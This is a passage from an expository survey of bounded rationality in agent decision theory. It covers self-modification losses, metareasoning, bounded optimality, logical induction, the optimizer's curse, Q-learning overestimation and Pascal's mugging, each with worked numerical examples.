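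Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, relax the last condition. Their agent is only epsilon-optimal at the start. It earns between 0 and 1 at each step and discounts the future, multiplying the value of each later step by a further factor γ, which is less than 1. The most it can earn from any point on, valued at that point, is 1/(1 − γ). Tětek and colleagues prove that by step t the agent's expected loss from self-modification, valued at step t, can reach about

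ε / γᵗ⁻¹

until it hits that maximum.

Suppose γ is 0.9 and epsilon is 0.01, so the most that the agent can earn from any point on is 10.

| Step | Greatest possible loss, valued at that step |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 (everything) |

This happens because discounting makes distant losses count for little at step 1. Losing all reward from step 67 onwards is a loss of 10 when valued at step 67, but only 10 × 0.9⁶⁶, or about 0.0096, when valued at step 1. That is within the agent's permitted error of 0.01. The agent could therefore turn itself into a program that works perfectly for 66 steps and earns nothing afterwards, and still count as epsilon-optimal when it made the change.

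Here the computation is at fault, since the beliefs and utilities may be perfect. More computing power helps slightly if it reduces epsilon. Cutting epsilon from 0.01 to 0.001 postpones the possible total loss by only 22 steps. Input errors, by contrast, cause a limited loss. If the agent optimises perfectly but its utility function is wrong by up to 0.01 at each step, it can lose at most 2 × 0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = 0.2, however long it has been running. It may make slightly wrong choices, but it has no reason to adopt a program that it considers worse.

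Tětek and colleagues accept the objection that the agent has lost almost nothing by its own standard, so designers who really care that little about step 67 have no reason to complain. They say the danger arises when designers care about the long run and add discounting only to make the calculation manageable.

The result also describes the worst case, and the paper doesn't claim that every such agent will deteriorate like this. It assumes that the agent can make any change at any time and that nobody can step in to correct it. It places a fixed limit on the size of the error, whereas real errors may vary at random and partly cancel out. The agent also stands outside its environment and changes itself through special actions, unlike a program that runs on a computer it can physically affect. An agent that knew it was imperfect might be more reluctant to rewrite itself, but the paper points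 out that the agent's reasoning about this would be subject to the same errors.

Later work has looked for conditions under which agents keep their good properties as they change. Löb's theorem was a serious obstacle for earlier research on agents that must prove that their actions will meet some criterion, because such an agent cannot in general prove that whatever its own proof system proves is true. Stuart Armstrong observed in 2013 that agents that reason with probabilities don't face this obstacle, but he did not show that they would keep their good properties. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results about when agents that maximise expected utility keep them.

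## Formal standards that a limited agent can meet

An agent that cannot carry out the ideal rule can still use its limited time and memory well, and researchers have proposed several exact definitions of doing so. Some apply to the thinking behind a single choice, others to a whole program or to what an agent learns over an endless series of choices.

### The value of a computation

Metareasoning is reasoning about which computations to perform and when to stop and act. It treats thinking as an action with costs and benefits. A computation is useful only if it might change the agent's choice, so its value is the expected improvement in the choice minus the cost:

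Value of a computation = expected utility of choosing after it − expected utility of choosing now − its cost

Suppose option A is worth exactly 5. The agent estimates option B at 4, with a normally distributed error whose standard deviation is 3, so B's true value has about a two-thirds chance of lying between 1 and 7. If it chose now, the agent would take A. A computation that reveals B's exact value changes the choice only if B is worth more than 5, and the probability of that is about 37%. In those cases B beats A by 2.06 on average, so the computation raises the expected value of the choice by 0.37 × 2.06 = 0.76. The agent should perform the computation if the resources it uses are worth less than that.

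With a standard deviation of 1 instead of 3, the same computation would improve the choice by only 0.08. The agent therefore needs to know how inaccurate its estimates are. Underestimating its own error is an input error, and it will lead the agent to skip computations that are worth running.

*Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987, republished 2013) applied this idea to a program that controls treatment in intensive care. The program has to estimate the probability that a patient has a certain condition. It can sample at random, which is slow but eventually precise, or analyse a simplified model, which gives a useful answer sooner. It can also follow a stored default rule. Horvitz compares the methods with curves, but invented figures show the same pattern. Suppose sampling takes ten minutes and gives an answer worth 90 units, the simplified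 model takes two minutes and gives one worth 70, and the default rule immediately gives one worth 40.

| Value lost per minute of delay | Sampling | Simplified model | Default rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 81 | 69 | 40 |
| 8% | 18 | 59 | 40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 40 |

The best method changes as the patient's condition becomes more urgent, even though the medical facts and the methods stay the same. Horvitz called this choice of the best available method "bounded optimality". He added that designers have to cap the effort put into choosing, because each decision about how to decide could itself require another.

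### When one computation is not enough

A simple metareasoning program can stop too early because it evaluates each computation as if it were the last one before the agent acts. Suppose option A is again worth 5, but B is now worth 9 if two claims are both true and 0 otherwise. Each claim independently has a probability of 1/2, and checking one reduces the payoff by 0.3.

B's expected value is 9/4 = 2.25, so the agent prefers A, which is worth 5. If it checked one claim and found it true, B's expected value would rise only to 4.5. A single check cannot change the choice, so the program values it at −0.3 and takes A. Checking both claims, however, would show a quarter of the time that B is worth 9, which is 4 more than A, for an average gain of 1.0. The agent needs the second check only if the first claim is true, so checking subtracts 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.45 on average. By taking A without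 checking, it gives up an expected net gain of 0.55.

Hay, Russell and colleagues proved in *Selecting Computations* (2012) that this mistake goes in only one direction, because whenever a program that looks one computation ahead would continue, the optimal program would too. According to *Learning to select computations* (2017), looking one computation ahead is optimal if each computation brings a smaller improvement than the one before, but otherwise leads to too little deliberation. Russell and Wefald found in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (1989) that the assumption behind looking one computation ahead is untenable in general, yet their program for the board game Othello used it and soundly beat a standard search program.

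Hay and colleagues treat metareasoning as a Markov decision process to find out what the optimal program would do. The states are the results of the computations so far, and at each step the agent either runs another computation, which lowers its utility by a fixed amount, or stops and acts. They prove that the expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by that amount. Suppose one move in a game wins half the time, and another wins either a third or two-thirds of the time, with equal probability. Knowing which it is would raise the chance of winning by 1/12 on average. If each simulated game lowers utility by 0.001, the optimal program simulates at most about 83 games on average.

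No such limit applies on a single occasion. The program keeps simulating while wins and losses are nearly level, and a level score has a 4/9 probability of being level again two games later. An optimal program can therefore spend more on a decision than the decision is worth. This can happen without any mistake, because at each point the money already spent is gone and another simulation is still worth its cost.

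The best computation to perform next also depends on options that the computation gives no information about. In another example from Hay and colleagues, option X is equally likely to be worth −1.5 or 1.5, and option Y is equally likely to be worth 0.25 or 1.75. Revealing either value reduces the agent's utility by 0.2. If these are the only options, the agent should look at X first. If there is also a third option worth exactly 1, the agent should look at Y first, because it can now take the third option if Y is worth only 0.25. A program therefore can't choose the best computation by giving each one a fixed score and performing the one that scores highest.

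### Bounded optimality

Since choosing computations well can take more work than the original problem, Russell and Subramanian apply the standard to programs. Let V(l, M, E) be the expected utility when machine M runs program l in a given set of environments E, each with a known probability. A program is bounded-optimal if

V(l, M, E) ≥ V(l′, M, E) for every program l′ that M can run

Utility here measures what the designer wants. Some program always meets the standard on a machine with finite memory. For example, a chess computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold any one of about 2^67,000,000 programs, and at least one of them must have the highest expected score under tournament rules.

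Russell and Subramanian construct bounded-optimal programs for a machine that reads postcodes and sorts letters. Letters arrive at irregular intervals. When the next one arrives, the machine must sort the current letter using its best reading so far or reject it. Suppose, for illustration, that the next letter is equally likely to arrive at any moment in the next ten seconds. A small neural network takes one second and is right half the time, a large one takes six seconds and is right 90% of the time, and a rejected letter is worth nothing.

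| Program | Expected share of letters sorted correctly |
|---|---|
| Small network only | 0.9 × 0.5 = 45% |
| Large network only | 0.4 × 0.9 = 36% |
| Small network, then large | 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 57% |

Running the small network first helps because the deadline is uncertain. If the next letter always arrived after eight seconds, running the large network alone would be as good as any sequence.

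In their simulations, Russell and Subramanian used 40 networks with different running times. On the same hardware, the best sequence achieved about 7% more utility than the best single network at the arrival rate that suited both. Its advantage grew as the arrival times became more variable.

The strict standard depends on the details of one machine, so they also define a looser one, modelled on the way computer scientists compare algorithms. A program is asymptotically bounded-optimal if some constant k exists such that, in all sufficiently complex environments,

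worst-case value of l on a machine k times as fast ≥ worst-case value of any other program on the original machine

Such a program needs only faster hardware to match its rivals. But the definition allows any constant k, and the result would be of little use if k were enormous.

One of their constructions needs a k of only about four when its components are optimal. It handles an unknown deadline by running the best program for a one-second deadline, then the best for two seconds, four, eight and so on. If the deadline comes at five seconds, the eight-second program is good enough. Running every program up to and including that one takes at most 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 = 15 seconds on the original machine, or 3.75 seconds on one four times as fast.

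### Who does the optimising

In all these cases, the designer does the optimising before the agent starts work. For the mail sorter this is easy, because the designer knows the speed and accuracy of each network and only has to order them. A standard algorithm finds the best order without trying every sequence. If the designer has to learn the networks and estimate their accuracy from examples, the loss is still limited. Suppose each learned network is within 0.01 of the best one with the same running time, and each accuracy estimate is within 0.005 of the truth. The finished program then falls short of the optimum by at most 0.01 + 2 × 0.005 = 0.02.

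For larger problems nobody has a comparable method, and Russell and Subramanian expect the strict standard to be difficult to achieve. The designer also has to supply the probabilities of the environments. If the designer gets these wrong, a program can be bounded-optimal for the wrong set of environments and make bad choices in the one it faces. Moving the problem to the designer may not avoid self-reference. If the environment contains someone who predicts the designer, the designer faces the paradoxes that the theory was meant to spare the agent.

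In *Decision Theory with Resource-Bounded Agents*, Halpern, Pass and Seeman (2018) model an agent that chooses a program and loses some of its payoff for the program's complexity, such as its running time. In their example, the agent must either say whether a number is prime or pass. A right answer wins $1,000, a wrong one loses $1,000, and passing wins $1. A quick test that is right two-thirds of the time is worth about $333 on average, so the agent should use it rather than pass if running it costs less than about $332. An exact test may be worth less than passing if it takes too long.

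This model also covers information that the usual theory treats as worthless. For example, a secret number from 1 to 1,000 is worth $1 million to the agent, but it is locked in a safe whose combination has 40 binary digits. Learning the first 20 digits gives the agent no information about the secret number, but it reduces the combinations left to try from about 1.1 trillion to about a million. At one a second, trying them all would take 12 days instead of 35,000 years.

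Halpern and colleagues also show how the effort of reading evidence can make people's opinions diverge. Two people start with slightly different views and are given the same evidence in the same order. Early evidence convinces one of them, who stops reading. The other reads on and finds stronger evidence for the opposite view. Both may have correctly weighed the effort of reading against its expected benefit, so their final disagreement need not come from a computation error.

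The model allows for doubt about mathematics by including impossible states, such as ones in which a composite number is prime. The agent can then give a mathematical claim a probability of two-thirds, but it still has to weigh every program by expected utility. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) criticises the continued use of probabilities for the results of unfinished computations, because keeping those probabilities consistent also takes computation. Halpern and colleagues therefore relax the assumption of logical omniscience about the facts, but they still assume that the agent is quite skilled at choosing programs.

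### Charging for information and cutting the model short

Another approach, information-theoretic bounded rationality, charges the agent for how far its choices depart from a starting habit. Let Q(x) be the probability of picking option x out of habit and U(x) its utility, between 0 and 1. The agent maximises its average utility minus 1/α times the information needed to change Q into its new choice probabilities. The solution is to pick option x with a probability proportional to

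Q(x) × e^(αU(x))

The number α measures how rational the agent is. When α is zero, the agent follows its habit, and when α is large, it almost always takes the best option.

Ortega and colleagues describe a procedure that makes such choices without comparing all the options. The agent draws an option from Q and accepts it with a probability that rises with the option's utility. If it rejects the option, it draws again. This resembles Simon's satisficing, except that what counts as good enough is partly random. Ortega and colleagues tested the procedure on a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers from 0 to 1. If the agent accepts option x with probability e^(α(U(x) − 1)), the averages can be calculated.

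| α | Options inspected | Utility obtained |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.99 |
| Exhaustive search | 1,000,000 | 1.00 |

The results would be the same for a billion options with the same distribution of utilities. But if only one option in a million were any good, the agent would need about a million inspections to find it. The procedure also assumes that calculating an option's utility takes a small, fixed number of steps, but that calculation is often the hard part of planning problems.

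A limited agent may also have to leave things out of its model. Peter Hammond studies this case in *Bounded Rationality with Subjective Evaluations in Enlivened but Truncated Decision Trees* (2026). A decision tree shows the agent's possible choices and the events that may follow. Where the agent cuts a branch short, it attaches a subjective evaluation, a number for how well things are likely to go from there. It then maximises expected utility within the shortened tree. After each decision, it keeps the part of the tree that still applies, adds detail to it and chooses again. Chess programs that score unfinished games work similarly.

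One of Hammond's examples is an agency that wants to deepen a village well. Suppose the extra water is worth 15 and the work costs 10, for a gain of 5. The agency then realises that the well might lower the water table under neighbouring villages. It can't model all the effects there, so it gives this outcome a probability of 0.3 and a loss of 20. The expected value of deepening the well is then 5 − 0.3 × 20 = −1. If a groundwater survey costing 0.5 would show whether the well is safe to deepen, the agency should pay for it, because surveying first and deepening the well only if it is safe is worth 0.7 × 5 − 0.5 = 3.

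Hammond calls a decision tree "enlivened" if it can grow in ways the agent could not have described beforehand. Earlier theories of unforeseen events usually assumed that at least the theorist had a complete list of possible states, but Hammond does without one. However, meeting his standard only makes the agent consistent with its shortened tree and its evaluations. He points out that an agent whose model excludes important possibilities can maximise expected utility and still end in disaster. This would be an input error, and detail added after each decision may come too late to correct it.

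### Logical induction

The standards so far require the agent to already have probabilities, including probabilities for mathematical claims it has not had time to check. In 2016, Scott Garrabrant and colleagues proposed a standard for these probabilities, called logical induction. They imagine a market in mathematical statements. Each day the agent sets prices between £0 and £1, and a share in a statement pays £1 if the statement turns out to be true. The prices are the agent's probabilities. Meanwhile, a separate program slowly lists theorems as it proves them.

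The traders in this market are computer programs that buy and sell according to the prices. A trader is efficient if its daily running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the number of days so far. The agent meets the standard, called the logical induction criterion, if no efficient trader can make an unlimited profit while risking only a limited loss.

Suppose the agent sets a price of 20p each day for "this digit of pi is 7", using a new and remote digit each time. If about a tenth of these digits are 7, a trader that sells one share a day receives 20p and pays out 10p on average. It makes about £100 in 1,000 days and its profit keeps growing, so the agent violates the criterion. If no efficient trader can spot a pattern in the digits, the price has to approach 10p, which corresponds to the probability that Savage's bettor wanted to use but could not use under the ordinary theory.

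A program can meet the criterion by simulating more and more of the traders, each with a limited budget, and setting prices at which their combined trades cannot make a profit. Such prices always exist because the rules require a trader's orders to change smoothly with the price. If the traders would buy at 10p and sell at 30p, their orders balance at some price in between.

The same device handles some statements about the agent itself. Consider "the price of this statement today is below 50p". If the price is well below 50p, the statement is true, so shares are too cheap. If the price is above 50p, the statement is false, so shares are too expensive. Over a series of such statements, the price converges to 50p.

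Garrabrant and colleagues derive many other properties from the criterion. The price of each statement converges, and the limiting prices obey the laws of probability. If an efficient program can generate a series of theorems, the market eventually gives them high prices without needing a proof of each one. Statements that nobody can prove or disprove have a limiting probability strictly between 0 and 1.

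These guarantees barely constrain the prices on a particular day. The agent could set absurd prices for the first million days and still meet the criterion, because a trader can make only a finite profit in that time. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* notes that the theory does not yet provide estimates of how much computation a reasoner will need for various tasks, or upper limits on what a limited reasoner can do.

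Good probabilities are also not enough for good choices. An agent that used them to maximise expected utility would still have trouble with counterfactuals, its predictions about actions it won't take. Occasional random actions would help, but Garrabrant considers requiring them unsatisfactory.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, avoid these counterfactuals by judging an agent only on rewards it actually receives. Their agent faces an endless series of decisions. Each time, it chooses an option and estimates its reward, which lies between 0 and 1. It also considers a set of hypotheses, which are programs that recommend an option and promise a reward for taking it. The agent must meet two conditions:

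- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must test it again and again by following its advice, and the hypothesis must keep falling further short of its promises.

The record of a hypothesis is the total reward from its tests minus the total it predicted. If it predicts 0.9 per test and the tests yield 0.6, its record falls by 0.3 each time, and the agent may keep rejecting it. If it predicts 0.6 and the tests yield 0.6, its record stays at zero. The agent's own estimate must then be at least 0.6 from some point on, and since the agent must not overestimate, it has to earn at least 0.6 on average.

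Suppose the agent can buy a series of the £1 tickets described earlier, each paying £20 if a remote digit of pi is 7. To keep rewards between 0 and 1, count a winning ticket as 1, a losing one as 0 and keeping the £1 as 0.05. One hypothesis recommends keeping the money and promises 0.05, which the agent always receives. Another recommends buying and promises 0.099. If the agent's choice of when to test this second hypothesis is unrelated to the digits, a tenth of the tickets win, so the hypothesis's record rises by about 0.001 per test on average and the agent can't keep rejecting it forever.

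The same is true of "buy" with a promise of 0.0999, or any other promise below 0.1. The agent must therefore earn about 0.1 on average, which it can only do by buying nearly every time. It has learned to act as if the probability were 1/10 without needing to represent any probability. The argument depends on the agent being unable to predict the digits better than chance, which appears to be true but has not been proved.

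The criterion also handles options whose payoffs depend on the agent's choice. In one example, the first option always pays 0.5, and the second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first and 0 otherwise. An agent that knew both values and took the better one would contradict its own prediction. The hypothesis "take the first option" comes with an estimate of 0.5, which is always correct, so an agent that meets the criterion learns to take that option almost every time. It never receives the 1, because the second option pays that only when the agent chooses the first. For the same reason, it learns to take one box in Newcomb's problem, unlike the learners that Bell and colleagues studied.

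### Tests, time and other agents

Oesterheld and colleagues show how to build such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, up to the limit of its wealth. The highest bidder decides what the agent does, pays its bid and receives the actual reward. Hypotheses that promise too much lose their wealth. Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance, so that it can eventually bid enough to be tested again.

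The agent needs more computing time than the hypotheses it considers, but only slightly more. If it had just the same amount, some hypothesis could compute the agent's choice in advance, recommend a different option and predict a reward of 1. The agent would have to test this hypothesis but never could, because its choice would always differ from the recommendation.

A good hypothesis may have to wait a very long time before it wins. In an example from Oesterheld and colleagues, hypothesis i receives an allowance of 1/(n × i²) in round n. Suppose hypothesis 100 would always deliver 0.9, but another hypothesis keeps winning with an accurate bid of 0.5. Hypothesis 100 has to save more than 0.5 from its allowance before it can win, which takes about 10²¹⁷¹ rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n × i²), it would take about six million. Both schedules satisfy the theory's criterion, so a designer who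 cares about finite time can't rely on the criterion alone to choose between them.

When two such agents play a game against each other, the criterion permits many outcomes. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem for this case. The agents can converge to, or arbitrarily close to, any pattern of play that gives each player more than that player could guarantee itself with a single fixed strategy. Conversely, each agent always earns at least its guaranteed amount in the long run, provided its hypotheses include the simplest strategies.

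In the earlier game between identical programs, defecting guarantees a reward of at least 1 and mutual cooperation gives each player 2, so the agents can learn to cooperate, even though each considers only its current reward and not later punishment. Cooperation can last if they tend to test defection in the same rounds. When a hypothesis recommends defecting and predicts a reward of 2.5, the agent then receives only 1, and the hypothesis loses credibility.

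But the theorem also allows them to defect 99% of the time and cooperate the other 1%, since that gives each an average payoff of 1.01. The criterion makes cooperation possible without making it likely. This is still an advance, because many standard learning rules always end in defection here.

### What the standards offer for one decision

Metareasoning, bounded optimality, logical induction and bounded inductive rationality differ in how soon their guarantees apply and in who bears the cost.

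| Standard | Guarantee | When it applies | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metareasoning, solved exactly | The best balance between thinking and acting, given the agent's estimates | At each decision | May exceed the cost of the original problem |
| Bounded optimality | No program on the same machine has higher expected utility | From the start | The designer has to search the possible programs |
| Logical induction | No efficient trader makes an unlimited profit from the agent's probabilities | In the limit | Computable, but with no useful estimate of the time needed |
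| Bounded inductive rationality | Average reward at least matches what any reliable hypothesis promises | In the limit | Slightly more time per decision than the hypotheses take, and possibly a very long wait |

The two standards that apply in the limit are little help to someone who has to decide today about a single ticket on pi, because an agent can meet either of them and still choose foolishly about this ticket. Metareasoning gives the definite answer worked out earlier, which is to buy without computing the digit unless computing it takes little effort, but it requires the probability of 1/10 as an input. A bounded-optimal program would also buy, provided the designer expected the digits to behave like random ones and could find the program.

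Oesterheld and colleagues accept a similar trade-off. Their agents can be constructed for any set of efficiently computable hypotheses, while bounded-optimal agents are generally hard to design. However, their agents behave sensibly only in the limit. They think it is a mistake to hope for more, because no theory can specify the best use of ten hours on a given computer for every problem, or the right odds for a bet today on Goldbach's conjecture, the unproved claim that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes.

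## Statistical analysis of choosing by estimates that contain errors

Most limited agents estimate how good each option is and choose the one with the highest estimate. That estimate is usually too high, because an option is more likely to come top when the agent has overestimated it. This happens even if the estimates are unbiased, meaning that the errors would average out to zero over many estimates of the same option.

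*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) gave this effect its name. In its simplest case, there are three options, each truly worth 0, and the agent's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is right on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85. With ten options the highest averages 1.54, and with 30 about 2.04. An agent that considers more options will overestimate the value of its choice by more, unless it also makes its estimates more accurate.

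The effect is weaker when some options really are better than others. The table gives results for three options whose true values are evenly spaced.

| Gap between neighbouring true values | Average overestimate of the chosen option | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 33% |
| 1 | 0.54 | 73% |
| 2 | 0.21 | 92% |
| 3 | 0.07 | 98% |

These figures come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a reader pointed out an error. A faulty simulation had led them to report an overestimate of 0.22 for a gap of 1, less than half the correct figure.

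Gelman (2026) points out in *The optimizer's curse* that the agent is not necessarily making bad decisions. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and only the forecast is wrong. But the forecast can matter for other decisions. An agent that paid 0.50 for the right to choose among the three worthless options would expect a net gain of 0.35 but lose 0.50.

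### Shrinking the estimates

The agent's choice also suffers when some estimates are less reliable than others. A reader of Muehlhauser's *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* (2011) gave an example with ten boxes of gold coins. One box is labelled 50, which is exact. The labels on the other nine can be off by almost 20 in either direction, and the highest of them is 60. Each of those nine boxes contains 45 coins, so someone who trusts the labels gets 45 coins instead of 50.

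Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, the agent's belief about such options before it studied this one. If the true values and the errors are both normally distributed, the calculation is short:

adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior average

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

This shrinks estimates towards the prior average, and shrinks unreliable estimates most. *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), by the blogger titotal, tests it on imaginary charities. They save an average of 0 lives per million dollars, with a standard deviation of 100. The errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 50 for well-studied charities, so w is 0.8, and 200 for speculative ones, so w is 0.2. An estimate of 200 lives for a well-studied charity becomes 160, while an estimate of 500 for a speculative one becomes 100.

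In titotal's simulations with 15 charities of each type, a donor who took the highest raw estimate chose a speculative charity 93% of the time. Ignoring the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives. With shrunken estimates, the donor chose a well-studied charity about 90% of the time and did better than with any of the other methods.

The bias disappears because the adjusted figure is the option's expected value given its estimate, whereas an unbiased raw estimate is only right on average for a given option. The ideal rule already requires the adjusted figure, so an agent that uses raw estimates is giving the rule the wrong input, even if the estimates are wrong only because the agent ran out of time to calculate.

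To correct the error, the agent has to know how widely the true values vary and how large its own mistakes usually are, neither of which it observes directly. Suppose the donor thinks the errors for speculative charities have a standard deviation of 100 instead of 200. Then w rises to 0.5, the estimate of 500 shrinks only to 250, and the speculative charity ranks first again. The donor also needs to know whether the errors are correlated, since correlation weakens the curse, and whether very large errors are more common than a bell curve implies. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Friedberg and colleagues, 2025) warns that such methods are sensitive to the choice of prior, arguably more so after selection. The paper studies online experiments, where companies use the same data to pick a change and to measure its effect, and it lets the amount of shrinkage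 vary between experiments to reduce this sensitivity.

The charity evaluator GiveWell doesn't explicitly correct for the curse, partly because these quantities are so hard to estimate. It does make some similar adjustments, such as multiplying the measured benefit of deworming programmes by 0.13 because most of the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. titotal thinks adding a general correction to these adjustments would partly count the same doubt twice.

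### Estimates built on other estimates

The bias gets worse when one estimate becomes an input to another. Gelman, Erwann Rogard and Hao Lu studied this in 2007, in decision trees where the agent picks the best option in each situation and then averages the values over all the situations. Suppose there are 100 equally likely situations, each with two options truly worth 0, and the errors again have a standard deviation of 1. The higher estimate in each pair averages 0.56. Averaging over the situations cancels most of the random variation but none of the bias, so the agent confidently values the whole tree at about 0.56 when its true value is 0.

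Q-learning, a common method for programs that learn the value of each action from rewards, repeats this at every step. After acting, the program moves its estimate for that action towards

reward + γ × highest estimate in the next state

where γ is the discount factor. Sebastian Thrun and Anton Schwartz analysed the resulting bias in 1993, as van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) recount in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*. If each estimate has a random error spread evenly between −ε and ε, and there are m actions, the target is too high by up to

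γ × ε × (m − 1) / (m + 1)

With ε = 1, ten actions and γ = 0.9, the overestimate is 0.74. The program then uses the inflated value to update the value of the preceding state. If every reward is zero and each state adds fresh errors of the same size, the overestimate reaches 1.40 after two steps back and 4.80 after ten, and approaches 7.36 as the number of steps grows.

The bias can change the program's choices because it is larger where there are more actions or noisier rewards. An equal overestimate everywhere would leave them unchanged. Thrun and Schwartz found a case in which the program never stops preferring an inferior policy. In an example from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook, moving right ends the game with no reward, while moving left leads to many actions whose rewards are slightly negative on average but sometimes high. A program that explores at random on 10% of its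 moves should go left only 5% of the time. *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) reports that after 500 games, Q-learning still went left nearly twice as often as it should.

In 2010 Hado van Hasselt proposed keeping two sets of estimates, learned from different experience. The program uses one set to pick the best action and the other to estimate its value, so an overestimate in the first set doesn't inflate that value. In tests by van Hasselt, Guez and Silver, the resulting estimates were on average much closer to the true values.

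Choosing an action with one set of estimates and valuing it with another can underestimate the value of the best action. Suppose one action is worth 1 and another 0, and each estimate has a normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate in a single set averages 1.20. With two sets, the program picks the better action 76% of the time, so its valuation averages 0.76. That is the right average for the action it picks, but too low for the best action available. *Maxmin Q-learning* (2020) therefore keeps several estimates of each action and chooses the action whose lowest estimate is highest. Changing the number of estimates adjusts the bias.

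The problem persists in Q-learning with neural networks. Double DQN, the usual adaptation of van Hasselt's idea, picks actions with one network and values them with an older copy of it, so the two share many errors. *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) notes that this only partly removes the bias. A related question arises when game-playing programs pass errors up a tree of moves, and the next section covers experiments on it.

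### Pascal's mugging

A small error in a probability can also ruin a choice if the possible payoff is large enough. *Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) describes a mugger who has forgotten his gun and instead offers to repay Blaise Pascal many times over if Pascal hands over his wallet. At first Pascal sensibly resists, giving the mugger a 1 in 1,000 chance of repaying ten times the money but a much lower chance of repaying 2,000 times.

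The mugger then claims magical powers to deliver any amount of happiness. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger has these powers and will keep any promise, however extravagant, at 1 in 10 quadrillion (10⁻¹⁶). Pascal values his wallet at one happy day, and the mugger promises him 1,000 quadrillion (10¹⁸) happy days. The expected gain is 100 − 1 = 99 happy days, so Pascal hands over the wallet. If he made a mistake, it was agreeing to a single probability before he heard the size of the promise.

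A program can make the same mistake because of how it stores or sets probabilities. Suppose the accurate probability that the mugger delivers N happy days is 1/(1,000 × N), so that every promise has an expected value of a thousandth of a happy day. Suppose also that the program can't assign a probability below 10⁻¹², perhaps because its designers thought nobody could justify a lower one.

| Happy days promised | Accurate probability | Program's probability | Value the program gives the promise |
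|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 10⁻⁶ | 10⁻⁶ | 0.001 |
| 10⁹ | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻¹² | 0.001 |
| 10¹² | 10⁻¹⁵ | 10⁻¹² | 1 |
| 10¹⁸ | 10⁻²¹ | 10⁻¹² | 1,000,000 |

The program hands over the wallet for any promise above 10¹² days. Its values and decision rule may be perfect, but it makes an error of up to one part in a trillion when it computes the probability. Lowering the probability floor to 10⁻¹⁰⁰ only makes the mugger promise more than 10¹⁰⁰ days, which takes him no longer to say. A program that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero has the opposite fault and will ignore an unlikely but real danger, however bad it is.

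Yudkowsky, who named the problem, designed his version to work without a floor on probabilities. In *Pascal's Mugging* (Yudkowsky, 2007), a stranger demands five dollars and threatens to simulate and kill an enormous number of people if refused. The victim uses a universal prior like AIXI's, which halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit of description. Suppose the stranger's story takes a million bits to describe, so its probability is about 10⁻³⁰¹⁰³⁰. The number 3^(3^(3^3)) takes very few bits to describe but has about 3.6 trillion digits, and multiplying it by that probability removes only about 301,000 of them. Yudkowsky's stranger uses a far larger number.

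One reply is that refusing to pay might just as easily save those people as kill them, so the possibilities cancel. Yudkowsky answers that they would have to cancel exactly. If the stranger's words make his threat even slightly more likely to be true than its opposite, that difference multiplied by the number of lives outweighs everything else in the calculation. Yudkowsky would sooner doubt his understanding of rationality than conclude that one should pay, but he could not formulate a rule that justified refusing.

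### Whether an exact calculation would refuse

The program in the table would keep its wallet if it calculated exactly, because its accurate probabilities fall fast enough. But an agent may have no exact answer to calculate if it gives a positive probability to every computable hypothesis that fits its evidence. In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*, de Blanc (2007) proves that such an agent's expected utilities converge only if its utility is bounded, meaning that it stays between some fixed minimum and maximum. The proof assumes that the utility function is computable and that the probabilities have a computable lower limit, as they do when each program's weight depends on its length.

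The proof works by finding hypotheses whose utilities grow faster than their probabilities shrink:

1. Number all programs, and let B(n) be the largest output that any of the first n programs produces when it stops. B grows so fast that it overtakes every computable function infinitely often.
2. For each of these record outputs, build a hypothesis that agrees with all the evidence so far but predicts an outcome at least that good or bad.
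3. The lower limit on the probabilities is computable, so one divided by it cannot stay ahead of B.
4. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore have a probability times utility of at least 1 in size, and a sum with infinitely many such terms cannot settle on a finite value.

Suppose the first hypothesis has a probability of 1/2 and a utility of 2, the next 1/4 and −4, the next 1/8 and 8, and so on. The expected utility is then the sum 1 − 1 + 1 − 1 …. A program that stops after 1,000 hypotheses gets 0, and one that stops after 1,001 gets 1. Extra computing power doesn't bring the program closer to a right answer, because the series has no limit.

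de Blanc (2009) extended the result in *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* to an agent that acts repeatedly. If its utility is a computable function of what it perceives and has no upper or lower bound, the expected utility of every policy is undefined. Refusing the mugger is then no better defined than paying him. This is a fault in the rule, or in the combination of prior and utilities that the rule has to work with, and not in the computation. AIXI escapes it if its total reward has a limit.

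Even a bounded utility function doesn't guarantee that a best policy exists. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes an agent that should eventually take a certain action but always does better by waiting one more step. If acting at step t is worth 1 − 1/t and never acting is worth 0, no choice of t is best. But an agent that accepts any policy worth within 0.01 of the upper limit of 1 can act at step 100.

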